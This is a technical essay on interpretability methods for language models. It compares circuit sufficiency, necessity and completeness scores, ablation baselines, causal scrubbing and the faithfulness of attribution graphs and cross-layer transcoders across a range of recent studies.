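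Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. A redundant circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, and Chang and Bergen (2025) note in *Bigram Subnetworks* that the only circuit performing one step is necessary but not sufficient. They looked for small sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current token alone. In a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to closely match these predictions. Ablating such sets badly damaged the models, and Chang and Bergen call the sets both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction. Neither result rules out other parameters that perform the same function.

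In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván object to counting the sufficiency gap as part of completeness. They imagine a model in which node A does the task while two other nodes output +1 and −1, which cancel out. The circuit made of A and the +1 node gives wrong answers, so it counts as incomplete, but deleting the +1 node makes it complete. This is odd if "incomplete" means that something is missing. The circuit also lacks the −1 node, so one could still call it incomplete, but the score doesn't distinguish between a missing part and an unwanted one. Reporting the gap for the empty set separately would be an easy improvement. For the two-names circuit that gap is 0.46, so most of the 3.09 appears only after heads have been removed.

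### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute incompleteness largely to OR gates and work out which experiments can find these gates. They built toy gates in which two attention heads feed one node. Each head outputs 1 normally and 0 when ablated, except that one head in the ADDER gate normally outputs 1.5. The node applies a function to x, the sum of the two outputs.

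| Gate | Function | Both heads on | One head on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Most ways of finding circuits use noising, which starts from a normal run and corrupts one part at a time. Corrupting one head changes the output of AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, so noising finds every input to AND and ADDER gates. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one part at a time. Restoring one head changes the output of OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates, so denoising finds every input to OR and ADDER gates.

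Some noising methods find only one of the two heads in an OR gate. Noising the first head has no effect, so these methods delete it permanently. The second head then becomes essential and stays in the circuit, so the order of the search determines which head is kept. Gradient-based methods estimate each head's effect while everything else is intact, so under noising they find neither head.

The smallest circuit that passes the sufficiency test can therefore differ from the smallest one that gets a good complement score. To be sufficient, a circuit needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. For a good complement score, it needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues derive this for gates connected directly to the output. This restriction matters because, in the earlier example, ablating the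 shared step X gives a perfect complement score even though the circuit includes neither input to the OR.

They proposed running noising and denoising together, and tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small with three search methods. Ablating the combined circuits did more damage than ablating noising circuits with the same number of edges. The combined circuits were about as sufficient as the noising circuits for two of the methods, and more sufficient for the gradient-based one. They also varied less between random seeds. With one method, which trains an on-off mask over edges, noising circuits of 1,000 edges on the two-names task differed from each other by about 90 edges more than the combined circuits did. This would be expected if noising selects arbitrarily among the inputs to each OR gate.

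The comparison also gives a rough idea of how the parts combine. Edges found only by noising should belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which fits the view that causes in these networks mostly have additive effects. The proportions of the gate types are less informative because they depended heavily on the search method. The classification also works only if the two circuits are about the same size, since otherwise many ADDER edges are misclassified.

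### Small circuits that leave a working remainder

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured sufficiency and the complement score on individual prompts. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active on any token, which makes the neurons easier to interpret. For each of 16 prompts, they added neurons to a circuit one by one, up to 50. To measure sufficiency, they set the neurons outside the circuit to zero and divided the resulting probability of the expected token by its probability in the full model. For the complement score, they set the circuit's own neurons to zero instead.

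The table gives five of the prompts, at the smallest size where sufficiency reached 0.95.

| Expected token | Neurons | Sufficiency score | Complement score | Complement score at 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "better" | 10 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| "eat" | 11 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| "read" | 10 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| "treasure" | 12 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| "mirror" | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

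Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but the model still predicts it without them. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that sufficiency saturates faster than the complement score falls, and they attribute the difference on prompts like this to redundant pathways.

How general the pattern is depends on the thresholds. If a complement score of 0.2 counts as low enough, circuits reached the sufficiency threshold first on only six of the 16 prompts and the complement threshold first on nine. But 0.2 is lenient compared with the 0.95 required for sufficiency. Of the 15 circuits that reached a sufficiency of 0.95, only four had a complement score of 0.05 or less at that size.

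Using probabilities also makes the remainder look stronger than it is. The full model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%, and the model without the three neurons gives it about 90%. In log-odds, this is a fall from about 7 to about 2, so the three neurons were contributing a great deal, even though the model still chooses the same word without them.

### What an attribution graph cannot contain

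To compute an incompleteness score for a pruned attribution graph, an experimenter ablates K in the pruned graph and in the original model. The earlier choices about error nodes, attention patterns and normalisation all apply to the graph's side of the comparison. It helps to add a third run, in which K is ablated in the unpruned local replacement model L, with inactive features clamped to zero:

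F(M∖K) − F(C∖K) = [F(M∖K) − F(L∖K)] + [F(L∖K) − F(C∖K)]

The last bracket is the effect of pruning, which a looser threshold would reduce. The threshold doesn't affect the bracket before it, which is the difference between the original model and the unpruned graph. Some of this difference comes from things that attribution graphs leave out by construction.

Inactive features have no nodes in the graph, even if their inactivity is part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. This suppression helps explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan at all, but the default graph doesn't include the suppressed features. Likewise, the toy OR gate's ReLU(1 − x) term is zero whenever either head is on, so a transcoder feature that computed this term would be inactive, and the graph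 would omit both the feature and the edges into it.

Attribution graphs capture redundant parts better than noising one feature at a time, provided those parts are all active. If two active features both feed a third, the unpruned graph includes both edges, even if the model would give the same answer without one of them. Noising the features one at a time could miss both.

Freezing the attention patterns can hide the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They found three other features that seem to respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They suspect that the features work by directing attention.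 They say this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

The sign of the gap helps show what is missing, although the incompleteness score doesn't include it. If the damaged model does better than the damaged circuit, the circuit probably lacks an alternative route. If the damaged circuit does better, the ablated features probably affected the model in a way the graph doesn't record, such as by changing its attention patterns.

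Cross-layer features can also hide intermediate steps. Suppose a model turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark" in an early layer and "Denmark" into "krone" in a later one. A cross-layer feature for Copenhagen can write both "Denmark" and "krone", because it contributes to the reconstructed outputs of both layers. The graph then has an edge from Copenhagen straight to "krone" and omits the step through Denmark.

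*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs while leaving out a step of its computation. The paper uses a two-layer toy model with hand-set weights, which takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, while separate transcoders for each layer preserved the two steps. The lookup table was easy to learn because there were only 16 possible inputs, and one may be much harder to learn in a real language model.

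The training penalty favours such shortcuts. It depends on the length of the vectors a feature writes when they are concatenated, so writing N equally long vectors from one feature incurs only about √N times the penalty of writing one, while using N separate features would incur about N times the penalty. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders with matched training had similar numbers across layers.

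The project's online write-up also compares graphs of Gemma-2-2B completing the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, so the completion looked like pure memorisation there. They acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be right, since nobody knows the model's true circuit. But the effect of suppressing the verb features is reasonable evidence that the model uses something like them.

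The incompleteness score may not detect a collapsed step. K can include only nodes in the graph, and the graph has no node for Denmark. Ablating the Copenhagen feature could remove "krone" from both the graph and the model, so their outputs would match. A more direct test blocks the information passing from the early layer to the later one in the original model. In the toy model, this destroys the behaviour, which shows that the second layer depends on the first.

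### A backup that is silent on the prompt

In a hypothetical attribution graph, one active feature supplies the entire logit difference of 4. The transcoder reconstructs everything perfectly, so the graph has no error nodes. If an experimenter removes that feature from the original model, a backup feature that was inactive on the prompt activates and supplies 3.8.

| | Nothing ablated | Active feature ablated |
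|---|---|---|
| Graph | 4 | 0 |
| Original model | 4 | 3.8 |

The graph has a sufficiency score of 1, but its incompleteness score is 3.8 and its complement score is 0.95. Adding more of the unpruned graph wouldn't make the circuit more complete, because the unpruned graph doesn't contain the backup either. The graph completeness score, a different quantity despite the name, would be perfect because there are no error nodes.

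Whether this makes the graph a bad explanation depends on what the graph is used to claim. It correctly shows what produced the original output, because the backup contributed nothing to that output. But it gives the wrong prediction for what would happen without the active feature, which matters to anyone who hopes to stop the behaviour by removing it. Niels and Iván treat the requirement to include backups as a debatable design decision.

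An experimenter can distinguish inactive backups from omitted active parts by running the damaged model again with all the other features held at their original values. In this example, the backup stays inactive, the model's logit difference falls to 0, and the gap disappears. If the graph had instead omitted a second route that was already active, as in the OR example, the gap would remain.

### Contrasting prompts

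Researchers can find silent features by comparing the prompt with another on which those features are active. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by pairing prompts about known names, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. Researchers can then add those features to the graph and trace what suppressed them. The same approach might help with attention. For example, swapping the order of the options in a multiple-choice question could reveal features that are active on the correct answer in either position.

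The remedy is partial because the researcher has to guess which contrast matters. Comparing a known name with an unknown one reveals features that respond to familiarity, but it could easily miss a backup that switches on only when another feature fails, which may not happen on any natural prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking instead for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This avoids guessing the contrast but takes one run per active feature. The two-names prompts in Llama-3.2-1B would need about 4,200 runs each, which is feasible for a small model. Finding backups that appear only after two ablations would take almost 9 million runs per prompt.

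Neither approach can recover a step if the cross-layer transcoder never learned a feature for it. A second graph built with per-layer transcoders might recover it. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that the circuit-tracer library now supports both types of transcoder. If the two graphs disagree about an intermediate step, the researcher can test that step in the original model.

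## How the ablation baseline changes the verdict

The ablation baseline can affect whether a circuit passes a test. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages, and their two-names circuit scored 87%. When Miller and colleagues changed the replacement value and a few other details of the test, the same circuit scored above 100% in some versions and below 0% in others.

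### What each baseline removes

Suppose an attention head writes 6 units of a signal when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 units when it is singular. Any signal of roughly this size makes later layers favour verbs, and the exact size determines whether they favour a singular or plural verb. The table shows what each baseline does to this head on a sentence with a plural subject.

| Baseline | Value written | What it removes | What it leaves |
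|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the head writes | Nothing |
| Mean over similar sentences | 5 | The difference between singular and plural | The push towards a verb |
| Resample | 4 from a singular sentence, 4 or 6 from a random one | What is particular to this sentence | The push towards a verb, plus another sentence's information |
| Noise | 6 plus a random number | Part of the signal, depending on the size of the noise | A blurred copy of the original |
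| Optimal | The constant that best preserves the model's outputs | Everything that varies between sentences | Whichever constant signal helps most |

The head never produces the mean value of 5 on these sentences. A resampled value is always one that the head does produce, but it may conflict with what the rest of the model has computed from the original sentence.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement doesn't depend on the prompt. Zeros, means, optimal constants and values from randomly drawn prompts all qualify. Adding noise to the real value is a partial ablation. Resampling from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with other names, is also partial because the matched prompt depends on the original.

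Ablating with noise can make an effect look more spread out across a model than ablating with a constant does. Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and corrupted the words for the subject. They then restored a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Gaussian noise on the subject reduced the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and a fitted constant reduced it to 8.7%. With noise, no window of five attention layers at the last token recovered more than 20.2% of the lost probability. With the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered more with noise, averaging 7.0%, than with the constant, averaging 1.7%.

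### The two-names circuit under other baselines

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in an ablation experiment, including the size of the units, the replacement value and the token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices. They then varied three of these choices in tests of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

The first change was to ablate edges instead of heads. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves connections between circuit heads running even if the circuit doesn't contain them. Ablating the excluded connections instead raised the score substantially. At the token positions named in the circuit, the median prompt scored well over 100%. This is awkward because this version of the test is the closest to what they had proposed. The extra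 connections were presumably lowering the logit difference on balance, so the 87% depended partly on connections that their diagram left out.

The second change replaced means with resampled values, both taken from sentences with three random names. Resampling gave systematically lower scores when the units were heads, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges. The third change was to ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies, which consistently lowered the scores.

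The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues computed the mean over more sentences. A mean over only a handful of sentences still contains traces of the particular names in them, which can push the model towards a wrong answer.

The baseline also changes the zero point of a normalised score, since it determines what a fully ablated model does. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) measures how often a circuit gives the expected one of two answers. When everything outside the circuit takes its value from a contrasting prompt, an empty circuit scores 0%, because the model gives the contrasting answer. When everything outside is set to zero, an empty circuit scores about 50%, which is chance. A circuit with a raw accuracy of 60% is therefore 60 points above the empty circuit in the first case, but only about 10 points above it in the second.

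### An edge that carries only positions

The clearest example comes from a model whose algorithm is known in advance because it was built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the string "xabx", the last output should be 2/4, or 0.5.

The model has two layers, but its first attention layer and second MLP do nothing. The remaining parts are the input, the first MLP, one attention head in the second layer, and the output. One edge runs directly from the input to the attention head. Miller and colleagues inspected the program and found that the head uses this edge only for the tokens' positional encodings, which it presumably needs to average over the right characters.

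If we ablate the edge by replacing its value with one from another string, say "bbxa", the characters change but the position codes don't. The head still receives the position codes it uses and the output is still 0.5, so the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. If we replace the value with zero, the position codes disappear, the head stops working, and the edge has to be included.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to test three automatic methods of finding circuits. The reference circuit contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but the methods used resampling or an approximation to it. All three fell short, and were penalized for leaving out an edge that doesn't matter under resampling. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to the edges needed under resampling, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit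 perfectly.

### Does the baseline define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation, because the ablation "partly determines the task". They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name GPT-2 produces.

This explanation is right for the compiled model, where the two baselines define different tasks and each has a correct answer, but it can't fully explain the two-names scores. Means and resampled values drawn from the same random-name sentences preserve the same shared information, so by this account they define the same task. They still gave different scores, as did means over more or fewer sentences. Some of the variation must come from damage caused by the replacement values themselves.

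The advice to use zeros has a similar problem. Later layers may rely on a head's usual output as a constant offset, and zeroing the head removes that offset along with any information. The head could then appear necessary for producing names only because the model works badly without its average output. Replacing the head's output with its mean over ordinary text would be better here, because this keeps the offset but removes the signal that a name should come next.

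Zero ablation can also make the wrong components look sufficient. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) selects attention heads for adapting models to low-resource languages and compares them with other sets, including one labelled "near-zero". With all other heads set to zero in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the near-zero set had the highest sufficiency on several languages. Yet removing that set did much less damage than removing the selected heads. The paper suggests that redundancy, or the removal of interfering heads, could explain the high scores. Sufficiency scores under zero ablation therefore need to be reported with necessity scores.

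Other results hardly depend on the baseline. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has been shown sums with one added to each answer, and identifies the heads that supply the extra one. The paper replaces these heads' outputs with zeros, with means over 100 ordinary additions, and with values tailored to each prompt. In all three cases, the model gives the ordinary sum every time. The choice of baseline may matter so little here because the heads perform an optional extra step, and the model can still produce a sensible answer without it.

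Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also checked their conclusions against a second baseline. They first used zero ablation on circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit did, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points for one of their two selection methods. Their conclusions also held with mean ablation. This makes it less likely that the small gap was caused by zero ablation itself, which could easily have produced it because losing an MLP block's usual output might damage every task alike.

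How much the baseline matters can depend on the rest of the method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they are to be backups in the two-names task. The score is the chance that a real backup ranks above another head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.70 with random values of matching mean and spread. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four. Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find backups with any of these baselines.

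### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to separate the harm done by losing information, which they call deletion, from the harm done by the replacement value, which they call spoofing. A replacement value spoofs if it makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or if it is inconsistent with the model's other activations and produces a state that never came up in training.

Their remedy is to replace the component with the constant that does the least harm:

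a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the full model's output on a prompt X, and M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a. L is a measure of the difference between the two, such as KL divergence, and E is the average over prompts. Gradient descent adjusts a, starting from the component's mean.

No total ablation has a lower expected loss than ablating with a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss. A total ablation writes values that don't depend on the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Like a*, zeros and means don't depend on the prompt, so any extra loss they cause can't come from removing more information about it.

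The choice of baseline made a large difference when Li and Janson ablated single heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the two-names task. The table gives, for the median component, the loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from each alternative. It also gives each method's rank correlation with resampling from a matched sentence that uses other names.

| Baseline | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with matched resampling |
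|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Random resample | 18% | 0.83 |
| Matched resample | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

Zeroing a typical component does about nine times as much harm as replacing it with the best constant. Zero ablation also ranks components rather differently from matched resampling, so the problem isn't only one of scale.

Li and Janson searched for the best 1,000-edge circuit under each baseline. The loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under matched resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under random resampling. They also compared manual circuits with circuits found by an automatic search. Under optimal ablation, the best two-names circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual one. Under the other baselines, the search found circuits with fewer edges and 84% to 85% less loss.

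Li and Janson take this as a point in favour of their method, since the manual circuits came from careful study and ought to score well. Another possible reading is that the constants, which are optimized separately for each circuit, make up for some of what a circuit lacks, which would narrow the gap between a good circuit and a mediocre one. The constants can't indicate which name is correct, because that changes from sentence to sentence, but they can supply whatever the sentences share, including the signal to produce a name.

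Optimal ablation and the advice of Miller and colleagues disagree here. In the compiled model, a separate constant for each position could supply all the position codes, and the edge from the input would drop out of the circuit. Under Li and Janson's definitions, the damage from zero ablation there is spoofing, but it is also the result that someone studying how the model tracks position is looking for. Optimal ablation is better for the narrower question of how much a component's variation across these prompts matters.

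### Causal scrubbing

All of these baselines allow a circuit to pass without anyone testing what its parts are supposed to mean. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is stricter. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, summarise it as two conditions:

1. If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other must not affect performance.
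2. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, the experimenter must be able to give it any value that it takes on training text.

Suppose a researcher labels a feature "Texas". Under the first condition, the researcher should be able to replace its activation on a prompt about Dallas with its activation on a prompt about Houston without changing the answer. If the answer changes, the activation carries information that the label doesn't cover. The second condition resembles resampling from all the training text. It removes any help the circuit would get from a shared template, and it leaves the irrelevant nodes as noisy as they normally are.

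The full procedure also separates every path from input to output, so one head can receive different replacements along different paths. Miller and colleagues left this separation out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through or skip each of the 24 attention and MLP layers, which gives 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, before dividing the attention layers into heads.

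A simple version of the first condition is easy to meet. Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts that differ in a single span. Replacing one example sentence with another of the opposite class lowered the margin by 2.87 in their six-example prompts. Replacing a sentence with a different one of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08, and patching in activations from such a prompt never moved it by more than 0.06. The same-class replacement is a control that most ablation experiments lack, and it shows that the effect comes from the change of class and not from the act of replacing a sentence.

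### Why OpenAI's researchers preferred means

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss with every other node held at its mean over the training text.

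These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Removing the circuits badly damaged performance, so they also passed a necessity test. The sufficiency test is more lenient than it looks, because after choosing the nodes, the researchers rescaled and shifted the circuit's logits to fit the task. They say it is unclear whether this is principled.

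In early experiments, they instead patched between the two prompts in each pair. This made good scores much easier to get, but they found the circuits unsatisfying. In one task, for example, the model sees a variable defined as either a set or a string, and later has to continue the variable's name with ".add" or "+=". The name varies from pair to pair but is the same within each pair, so patching from one prompt to the other leaves it unchanged. The circuit can therefore omit any nodes that copy the name to the end of the prompt without getting a worse score, although the model can't do the task without them.

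This is the same situation as in the compiled-model example, but in a trained model. Gao and colleagues give no scores for the comparison, but the argument only requires that the patched prompts share something the model has to compute.

The researchers concede that their circuits are "not fully faithful" by the standard of causal scrubbing. The first condition holds for only some tasks. They tested it partly by forcing every node to take one of two values, which often worked. But some nodes have at least three meaningful levels, such as one that distinguishes being outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. They found the second condition much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

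They defend using means because an unnatural state should hurt a circuit far more often than it helps. This is plausible for values that contradict one another, but means can also help the circuit. If an omitted node normally fluctuates and disturbs the answer, freezing it at its mean removes a disturbance that the circuit would face in the real model. That would fit the lower scores that Miller and colleagues got from resampling, as well as the difficulty of the second condition.

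*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes the opposite view, treating the score under resampling as an upper bound on what a circuit can do alone. This makes sense to the extent that the rest of the model still supplies whatever the prompts share. But the resampling score isn't an upper bound on scores under other baselines, since the two-names circuit scored higher under mean ablation.

### The zero baseline inside an edge weight

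An attribution graph already has a baseline of zero activation, even if nobody runs an ablation. An edge weight is the source feature's activation times a linear weight, a × w. This is exactly the target's input with the source on minus its input with the source off, when everything else stays fixed.

A researcher can use the feature's activation on a contrasting prompt, a′, as the baseline. The edge then becomes (a − a′) × w. The invented example below has one target and three source features.

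| Source feature | Activation on the prompt | Activation on the contrasting prompt | Weight | Usual edge | Contrastive edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "Three different names" | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |

The usual edges add up to 11, the target's input on the original prompt. The contrastive edges add up to 6, the difference between 11 and the target's input of 5 on the other prompt. The strongest source in the usual graph disappears from the contrastive graph because it is equally active on both prompts. The third feature has no node in the usual graph, but it matters as much as "Mary" in the contrastive graph because its absence helps distinguish the prompts.

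The contrastive sum is exact only if the attention patterns and normalisation denominators are the same on both prompts, which they usually aren't in a real model. The two prompts' tokens also have to line up.

Both versions are equally correct, but they explain different things. The usual edges show what produced the target's input, and the contrastive ones show why it was that input rather than another. A researcher who draws a graph with the usual edges and tests it by patching from a similar prompt is building the graph to explain the first and testing it on the second. The feature for "a name comes next" could fail that test however much it contributes. *Matryoshka attribution* gives some evidence that such mismatches matter. Gradient-based methods that did well when the test used activations from another prompt did much worse when it used zeros.

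### When zero is a natural value

Zero is a sensible baseline for a single sparse feature. A transcoder feature can't be negative and is off on most tokens, so later layers were trained mostly on inputs without its contribution. A feature that activates at strength 8 on one token in a thousand has a mean of 0.008, so zero and the mean over ordinary text are practically the same. The argument is weaker for the few features that are active on nearly every token.

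It also applies only to one feature at a time. In the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues, about 88 features are active on an average token. If pruning keeps a tenth of them, a sufficiency test leaves about nine. Being inactive is normal for each of the removed features, but the model may never encounter a token with only nine active features.

An attention head's output has no comparable off state. Its attention weights always add up to 1, so the head always copies something, and its average output is generally not zero. Zeroing the output can therefore remove an offset that later layers depend on.

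Setting an error node to zero doesn't return it to a resting state, because an error of zero means that the transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output perfectly, which rarely happens. Training with an adjustable offset should bring the average error over all text close to zero, so zero may be near the mean. Every individual error can still be large, however, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

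Besides keeping the errors or zeroing them, one can replace them with errors from a contrasting prompt. Suppose the original prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the contrasting one asks about Oakland. The Oakland errors still contain whatever the transcoder fails to capture about questions of this kind, but if they contain part of an answer, it is the wrong one, "Sacramento". A graph that still produced "Austin" would have to get it from something other than the errors. Like all patching, this test would give the graph credit for anything the two prompts share. Nobody appears to have run it on a pruned attribution graph.

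### What a mean is an average of

Mean ablation changes nothing if the mean is taken over a single prompt, because that mean is the prompt's own activation. Optimal ablation fails in the same way. If the constant is fitted only on the prompt under study, the best constant is the original activation, and the loss is zero for any circuit. Testing a graph with either baseline therefore requires other prompts, and any claim about the graph then depends on those prompts.

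Averaging over all positions within the prompt doesn't avoid this problem. The average mixes the activations for "Dallas" with those for "the" and "of", and it may include some information about the answer.

A mean baseline, taken over ordinary text, avoids the problem, but for sparse features it is close to zero. It is more useful for attention outputs and errors.

A baseline averaged over similar prompts keeps what they have in common. For example, the prompts might be 50 questions of the form "the capital of the state containing...", one for each state. A "capital" feature that is active at 5 on all of them has a mean of 5, so it stays fully active. A "Texas" feature that is active at 8 on only one of them has a mean of 0.16. The test then measures whether the graph explains the answer for a particular state, given the form of the question. The baseline also leaves every state's feature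 slightly active at once, which no real prompt would do.

The family has to be large and properly aligned. For arithmetic, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) averages activations separately at each token position, over a large set of number pairs that don't appear in the evaluation, and writes each average back at the same position. This is much harder for a prompt with no obvious template. Li and Janson make a related complaint that matched prompts take ingenuity to construct and may not exist for more general behaviours.

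### Neurons under zeros and means

Arora and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison for graphs of this kind. In their main experiment, they scored neurons using the difference in activation between a singular and a plural sentence. In an unpaired version, they used the activation itself, which is the same zero baseline as in an attribution graph. In both versions, they tested the neurons by setting all the others to their means.

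Circuits made of neurons were still much smaller than circuits made of the MLP layers' output dimensions. The method that freezes attention and normalisation also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients, an older method that averages gradients over several steps. Both findings held when Arora and colleagues repeated the unpaired test with zeros instead of means.

It is reassuring that the methods kept the same order under both baselines, but a given circuit may still score differently under each. The unpaired version also still involves a contrast, because its metric is a logit difference, which an attribution graph for the single output "are" doesn't use.

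Arora and colleagues also report results on larger components of Llama 3.1 from the MIB benchmark, which ablates with activations from a contrasting prompt. Over five tasks, a gradient-based method had an average distance from the full model of 0.08 (0 is best) when it chose edges using the same kind of activations, and 0.15 when it chose them using mean activations. Some of that gap may be due to using the same kind of ablation to choose the edges and to test them.

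### Choosing a baseline for an attribution graph

The safest design holds the graph fixed and changes only the replacement values. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for sets of attention heads, testing them by removal and by patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit is correct for all of these tests. For an attribution graph, the natural first test sets features to zero, since the edge weights already use zero as their baseline. The second replaces them with their values on a contrasting prompt. If the graph passes only one of the two tests, the researcher learns whether it explains the output itself or only the choice between two outputs.

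The biases in the table are tendencies, and any of them can reverse when the ablated parts work against the behaviour. "Completeness" refers to the incompleteness score, the gap between the graph and the model after the same nodes are removed from both.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Sufficiency | Necessity | Completeness | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Can the graph produce the output with everything else off? | Too low if later layers expect the missing offsets | Too high for the same reason | Gaps too large, since the graph's run has far more zeros than the model's | How errors and attention outputs were treated, and a random set of the same size |
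| Mean over ordinary text | Can it do so with everything else at its usual level? | Somewhat too high, because normal fluctuations are gone | Fairly neutral for single nodes | May miss parts that only steady the output | The text used and the number of tokens |
| Mean over similar prompts | Does it explain what is special about this prompt? | Too high, because the template comes free | Too low for anything the prompts share | Misses omitted parts that handle the template | The prompts, their number and how positions were aligned |
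| Contrasting prompt | Does it explain this answer as opposed to that one? | Too high from shared information, too low if the other answer intrudes | Too high if the replacement pushes towards the other answer | Misses anything the two prompts share | Both prompts, the raw scores on each, and a control prompt with the same answer |
| Noise | How well does the output survive a blurred signal? | Too high if much of the signal remains | Too low if much of the signal remains | Misses parts that still work when blurred | The size of the noise and the spread over repeated draws |
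| Optimal constant | How well could the model do without this prompt's information? | The highest of any fixed replacement, and meaningless if fitted on one prompt | A lower bound on the harm | Gaps too small if the constants make up for missing parts | The fitting prompts, separate test prompts, and whether the constants were refitted for each removal |

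## Where graph scores and ablation tests disagree

Ameisen and colleagues rate attribution graphs with two scores, graph completeness and graph replacement. Both scores come from the edge weights of one normal run, so they require no ablation and no choice of baseline. A graph can score well on both and still fail a sufficiency test, or score badly on both and pass.

### Two scores from the edge weights

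The graph replacement score is the share of path strength reaching the output that comes from paths that start at a token and pass only through features. The invented graph used earlier has one token, one error node and two features, F and G. The token's influence on the logit was 0.81 and the error node's was 0.19, so the replacement score is 0.81.

The graph completeness score works node by node. If e(t) is the share of node t's input that comes from error nodes, then

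graph completeness = Σ influence(t) × (1 − e(t)) / Σ influence(t)

where the sums run over the features and the output. In the same graph, the error node supplies a quarter of F's input and none of G's or the logit's. If the logit has a weight of 1, F a weight of 0.75 and G a weight of 0.25, completeness is 1.81/2, or 0.91. It is higher than the replacement score because the logit gets full credit for receiving all its input from features, even though one of those features is partly unexplained.

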